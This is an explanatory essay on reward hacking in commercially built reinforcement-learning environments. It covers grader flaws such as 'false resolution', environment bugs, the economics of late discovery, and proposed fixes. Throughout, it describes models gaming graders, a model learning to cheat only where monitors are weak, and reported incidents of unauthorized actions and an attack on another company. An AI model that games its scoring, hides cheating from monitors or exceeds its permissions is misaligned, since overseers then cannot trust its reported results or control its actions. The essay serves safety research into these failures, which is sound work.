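To make a simulated help desk, for example, a builder might copy a customer-support program, fill it with invented customers and write several hundred tasks. If the grader checks only whether each complaint has changed from "open" to "resolved", a model can score well by clicking "resolve" without helping anyone. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* lists this fault among the common ones, under the name "false resolution". Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, wrote the list in June 2026 for companies that sell environments.

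For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories, half of them on calls and half in writing. The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though they thought models had become less prone to it over the past year. A grader is rarely right on the first try. "It takes many many iterations to check against reward hacking," one founder said, without saying how many or how long each takes. Builders also have to check with the models available to them, while the buyer may be training a newer one.

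After the sale, the builder often can't see what happens. One founder said it would be hard to tell whether customers used the environments for reinforcement learning or to produce examples for fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the help desk's flaw does harm once the model happens upon it, while in fine-tuning the model imitates whatever attempts scored well, including false resolutions. Countdown-Code showed that even a small share of bad examples can be enough to start a model exploiting its scoring.

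According to Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), laboratories also reuse simulated websites for later models and feed old attempts back into training. Correcting the grader does not remove the wrongly rewarded attempts already in the archive, so someone has to find and delete them separately, as OpenAI did in the goblin case.

The market makes it harder for news of a flaw to spread. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 environment companies, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. An exclusive environment costs four or five times as much as one the builder can also sell to others, so several laboratories may be training on the same help desk. If one laboratory finds a flaw in it, the others benefit only when the builder is told, and the laboratory has little reason to help its competitors. Some laboratories build environments themselves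 partly to keep their training priorities secret, and the same concern probably limits what they tell outside builders.

A few steps have published durations, though they come from different companies and kinds of work. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data company Mercor, says how long it takes to write tasks. Auriel's *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell* gives a time for reading attempts. AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) has a figure for Cursor, which trains its coding model on interactions with its own users.

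| Step | Who can see what | Published duration |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a task | Builder sees the grader, but not the model that will train on it | 10 expert hours, in Foody's example |
| Testing the grader | Builder sees exploits by the models it has | None |
| Waiting to be used | Laboratory knows the schedule, builder usually doesn't | None |
| Training | Laboratory sees scores and attempts | About 5 hours per cycle at Cursor |
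| Reading ten attempts | Laboratory, or builder before the sale | About 90 minutes |
| Reviewing a suspect task | Whoever has the task, its tests and the attempts | About 2 hours, in the SWE-bench Pro review |
| Telling the builder | Builder sees only what the laboratory sends | None |
| Repairing and redelivering | Builder sees the flaw, laboratory waits | None |

No one has published how long the handoffs between the two companies take, and they could easily be the longest steps. Contracts often run by the quarter, so a builder that hears about problems only at renewal could wait 13 weeks. Foody says some leading laboratories buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. If such a buyer took a month to report a flaw in grading code that all the tasks share, another 50,000 flawed tasks would arrive before then.

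Cursor doesn't have this problem because it both collects the interactions and trains the model. Its five hours are the length of a training cycle, not a diagnosis, but a cycle that short provides new evidence several times a day.

### What a late discovery costs

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to the people Barber and Denain interviewed. Foody gives a wider range of $50 to $10,000. Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the cost from the length of an attempt, the price of computing and the number of attempts:

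500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 over the life of the task

If a laboratory finds the help desk's flaw before training, it loses what it paid for the tasks. If it finds the flaw after five runs, it has lost $2,600 on each $200 task and $4,400 on each $2,000 task.

The $2,400 was a projection, made in August 2025 for about a year later, by a company that sells expensive tasks and would like laboratories to buy them. Most of its inputs are open to question. The 64 attempts supposedly follow DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reports 16 attempts per question for R1-Zero. The $15 is what xAI charged customers for its Grok 4 model, which includes a markup. The table changes one input at a time, with a threefold markup as an assumption:

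| Assumption | Compute per task, one run | Compute per task, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $480 | $2,400 |
| Computing costs a third of the customer price | $160 | $800 |
| 16 attempts instead of 64 | $120 | $600 |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt, typical in August 2025 | $96 | $480 |

Mercor's training run on GLM 4.7, an open Chinese model, falls within this range. It used 1,800 tasks and about $500,000 of computing, or $278 per task. If a flaw is found after five runs, the wasted computing costs more than a $200 task under every assumption in the table, but more than a $2,000 task only under the published one.

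Savings on computing alone are a weak argument for having a person review every task first. At two hours per task and $150 an hour, Foody's example rate for an expert, a review costs $300. If reviews catch every flaw and each flaw would have wasted $2,400 of computing, reviewing breaks even when one task in eight is flawed. With the $600 estimate, half of the tasks would have to be flawed. Anthropic flagged a little over 10 percent of its environments during the April freeze.

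Auriel W describes researchers throwing out a vendor's environments because the model had learned the wrong things and the training run was ruined. The loss includes whatever the model learned from all the good tasks in the same run. This loss is hard to price, which may be why the published estimates leave it out.

### Is it the model or the environment?

Many environment faults don't involve an exploit. Auriel W's examples include a "stale cache", where the environment shows the model outdated information. In a simulated sales program, the model checks a customer's record, makes a sensible decision based on it and loses points because the record was minutes out of date.

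Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. In four it handles the customer's record properly, and in the other four it just sends a promotional email. Stale data causes all four proper attempts to fail, while two of the emails happen to score. GRPO then gives those two emails an advantage of +1.73 and every proper attempt −0.58, so the model learns to send emails and leave the records alone. None of the attempts involved cheating, so a monitor looking for it would find nothing.

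This bug appears when the system is under load, so a builder can easily miss it. Kourabi and Patel mention systems that run more than 10,000 copies of an environment at once. A builder who runs ten at a time could test for weeks without seeing a fault that the buyer would hit in the first hour.

Auriel W also describes environments that don't fully reset, so something left over from one attempt changes the score of the next. Others return a default value when a request takes too long, which teaches the model that the request always works. Scores can be rounded so coarsely that a mediocre answer gets the same score as an excellent one. Some environments include a button that doesn't exist in the real product, and the model comes to depend on it.

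To tell these faults from a failure of the model, Auriel first asks whether a person could solve the task with exactly the information the model had. If not, more training won't help and the environment needs repair. If a person could, Auriel next checks whether the model reached the right answer by a shortcut the grader missed. If the model had the information it needed but at least five attempts at the same kind of task go wrong at the same point, it probably lacks training on that decision.

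One of Auriel's examples shows why the first question matters. An agent had to repair a program that failed when variable names contained a forward slash. It replaced the slashes with underscores, wrote its own tests and passed them all, but it failed the reference tests. It would score 0 whether the model or the environment was at fault. If the task description told the agent how to rename the variables and it did something else, the model was at fault. If the description left the choice open and the tests accepted only one answer, the environment was at fault, as with the pylint task.

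The checklist for reading attempts classifies a missed shortcut as a training problem, while the article for vendors classifies it as a fault of the environment. The second label seems more useful for deciding who has to act, since the builder can change the grader and the laboratory can't expect the next model to avoid the shortcut.

Auriel W's rule of thumb is that if more than 5 percent of attempts fail because of the environment, the team should fix the environment before anything else. Ten attempts are too few to check this, because at a failure rate of exactly 5 percent, there is a 60 percent chance that none of them will show such a failure. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the team would need to read 59 attempts, which would take almost nine hours at Auriel's pace of nine minutes each.

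### A former contractor's account

Sometimes a builder's own staff know about a fault from the start. In August 2026, @SkyeSharkie, who had just lost a job at an unnamed training-data company, described the work in a post on X. The company made environments for teaching models to operate software. According to the post, nearly all of them were rushed and didn't behave like the programs they copied. Staff could mark an environment as broken, but managers "greatly discouraged" it because it reduced the volume of data. Instead, staff were supposed to find the parts that still worked and write tasks that avoided the rest.

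According to the post, the company encouraged both its staff and the models generating example data to work around the faults until the grader recorded a success. If so, some of the examples showed a model the behaviour that laboratories are trying to prevent. The post also says that the environments used placeholder names for only some of the software, so a model that saw a real name couldn't conclude that it had left the simulation.

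This is one person's testimony about one unnamed employer, and nobody has confirmed it. The author believes the rest of the industry works the same way. Barber and Denain's interviews support the claim about bad environments. A laboratory researcher told them that many website copies are hastily generated with AI and too buggy to be useful, and others complained that quality control breaks down as production grows. The interviews do not support the more serious claim that managers discouraged staff from reporting bad environments.

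The same former contractor later said that people in the data industry had reported that Anthropic had paused buying training data from outside vendors. The contractor attributed the pause to broken products rather than reduced need, and had separately heard that Anthropic was enlarging the team that checks purchased data. All of this is second-hand and from unnamed people.

A slowdown in purchases is easy to confuse with the summer pause in training, which Anthropic announced and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reported. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention purchases. A company that had just paused part of its training might well buy less for a while, whatever it thought of the quality of what it was buying.

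The contractor also blamed the laboratories, whose orders reward volume. That criticism seems fair, if incomplete. A builder that is paid $500 for each accepted task and hears nothing about the bad ones has a strong incentive to write more tasks and little incentive to check the old ones for flaws.

### Ways to shorten the loop

Buyers want tasks that are hard but possible. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed look for a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A success through a loophole also counts, so an impossible task with one rare exploit passes this filter. If the exploit is the only success among 64 attempts, it gets an advantage of +7.9.

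A blind solve deals with part of this. Another person attempts the task without seeing the reference solution, and the grader scores the result. If that person succeeds, the task is possible. If the grader rejects a correct solution, the tests are too strict. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its models to confirm beforehand that every hacking challenge is solvable. But a blind solve doesn't show whether the grader accepts wrong answers. In the help desk example, a conscientious person would settle the customer's complaint, click "resolve" and get full marks, and the flaw would go unnoticed. Blind solves are also slow for long tasks, some of which take a person up to a month, according to Foody.

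Reading attempts before the sale is more likely to reveal a weak grader. Foody says Mercor runs the model it wants to improve ten times on each task, scores the attempts, and has people and AI agents check whether the scores are right. Ten attempts give a 95 percent chance of seeing an exploit only if the model uses it more than about a quarter of the time. But if 100 tasks share grading code, their 1,000 attempts give the same chance of seeing an exploit that occurs in only 0.3 percent of them.

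But at 90 minutes of reading per task, checking 50,000 tasks a month would keep about 470 people busy full time. A builder with 20 employees has to leave most of that work to AI agents, which make the mistakes described earlier.

A trial training run comes closest to real use because the model can adapt to the grader. Mercor's run on GLM 4.7 raised the model's score on corporate law tasks from 4.7 to 26.6 percent. The model also improved on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, which was not part of the training. That improvement would be less likely if the model had learned only what Mercor's graders reward. Foody sells the tasks and doesn't say in the talk how much of the gain anyone checked by hand.

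A trial that finds no exploit doesn't show that a task is safe, because small models often miss loopholes that larger ones use. Simulating the onset of an exploit, as SimHack does, takes less computing but only works for exploits someone has already labelled. A trial also costs $278 per task, more than the cheapest tasks themselves, so a builder could run trials on just a sample from each batch. That should be enough to find flaws in code the tasks share.

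All of these checks happen before the sale. Afterwards, the most useful thing a laboratory could send the builder is the attempt that exposed the flaw. Laboratories may hesitate, because full attempts reveal how an unreleased model works and a competitor could train on them. But most repairs don't require the full attempt. The builder could reproduce the false resolution in minutes from the model's actions on the help desk, the score and the version number, without seeing the model's reasoning.

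Some channels between labs and environment builders already exist. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, advises some of them on construction, and has built a platform for dealing with them. They also believe it requires vendors to use particular sandbox software in most domains, which should make flaws in the shared parts easier to fix everywhere. None of this shows how quickly a builder hears about a bad task.

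In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) propose placing repair teams inside Chinese laboratories. From conversations with employees, they conclude that the laboratories assign too few people to the problem, partly because slowing development seems too great a sacrifice. They are seeking partners and funding, which gives them a reason to present the problem as serious. But they also report that two thirds of the environments Xiaomi released with MiMo v2.6 leaked information through the project history. An earlier MiMo team had described finding and fixing the same leak, so knowing about a flaw evidently isn't enough to keep it out of the next batch, or at least out of the public release.

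The quickest report might come from the model itself, during the attempt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) proposes letting a model appeal against a broken task, with evidence that another program can check, such as a missing file. The model also states the probability p that its appeal will succeed, and training penalises it by the Brier score:

penalty = (p − result)²

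where the result is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose an appeal really has a 30 percent chance. A model that says 30 percent has an average penalty of 0.21, while one that says 90 percent has an average penalty of 0.57. Exaggerating therefore doesn't pay. Hard cases go to more capable judges and finally to a person. To keep the model from simply staying silent, the trainers would sometimes force it to make an appeal and would include tasks they know to be impossible.

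This should work best for tasks the model can't complete as intended. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 exploited the tests far less often when it could hand the task back, even though it hadn't been trained to use that option. Loopholes are harder, since the model has to give up an easy reward to report one. *reporting tasks as reward hackable better than inoculation* suggests rewarding such reports. A judging model would confirm them, and if it couldn't demonstrate the flaw, a second model trained to exploit graders would help. If the exploit always earns 1 point and judges confirm 90 percent of true reports, a confirmed report has to earn more than 1.11 points for reporting to be the better choice. The judges then act as a grader too, so a model could learn to write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist.

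### Is repairing environments enough?

Anthropic has the best evidence that repairing environments matters. It has found that environments that reward cheating, or that can't be solved without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In its simulation of the Hugging Face attack, only the model deliberately trained to exploit carried out the attack, which also suggests that repair matters. Anthropic suspects that its work on environments prevented worse incidents than the ones it had.

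Many easy repairs also remain. Even *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design*, which argues that repair must eventually fail, says that the setup behind the Hugging Face break-in looked almost designed to produce reward hacking. By its account, the agents had an impossible task with missing files, a grader that couldn't detect this, nobody to complain to and hardly any monitoring. Any competent judging model would have flagged attacking another company as wrong, but the system never used one to check.

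Others would change the tasks as well as the graders. *we need to rl less* recommends catching exploits, making sure tasks are solvable, and training on problems that a model solves about once in four tries. In a group of eight, the two successes would then get +1.73 each, instead of +2.65 for a single success, and a model with a decent chance of succeeding honestly would depend less on exploits for reward. But laboratories would have to give up the hardest tasks, which they pay most for. Easier tasks also don't reliably prevent exploiting, since most of Wong, Engels and Nanda's runs on them still ended in it.

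The case against relying on repair is that there is no end to the possible exploits. Each new tool and each longer task gives a model more ways to reach a high score, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* argues that nobody can block them all in advance. The computing power available for finding exploits grows every year, while people still find many of the flaws by hand. Using AI to improve the graders helps, but graders have less information to learn from. A model in training gets a score for each of millions of attempts, while a grader can learn what people actually want only from a limited number of human judgments.

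*some thoughts on the environment problem in agent training* says the problem has no complete solution and instead proposes detecting exploits and removing them from the run. That may be enough if cheating lowers a model's score on average. Suppose an exploit works in 10 percent of environments and earns 1 point there. Everywhere else, a monitor catches half of the attempts to cheat and deducts 1 point for each. A model that tries to cheat everywhere earns 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or −0.35 points on average, so it would do better to fail honestly.

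This calculation assumes that the model can't tell the environments apart. But reinforcement learning rewards it for doing so, and a model that learns to recognise the 10 percent can cheat there safely and behave well everywhere else. Its overall exploit rate would fall, and the laboratory might mistake that for success. Repairing environments also doesn't show why a model behaves well. A model that is honest only because cheating earns no reward may act differently in real work, where there are plenty of loopholes.

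For the next few model generations, both positions lead to much the same work. They differ on what happens when only a few flawed environments remain. Cutting the flawed share from 10 percent to 1 percent would still leave a laboratory that buys 50,000 tasks a month with 500 new flawed ones each month. If a model learns only tricks that work in the environments where it found them, the harm is minor. If it learns a general habit of looking for tricks, the remaining 1 percent could cause most of the harm. The Countdown-Code result gives some reason to worry about this, though not every model there reacted. A more direct test would be to train copies of one large model with 10, 1 and 0.1 percent flawed environments, then test them on unrelated work.
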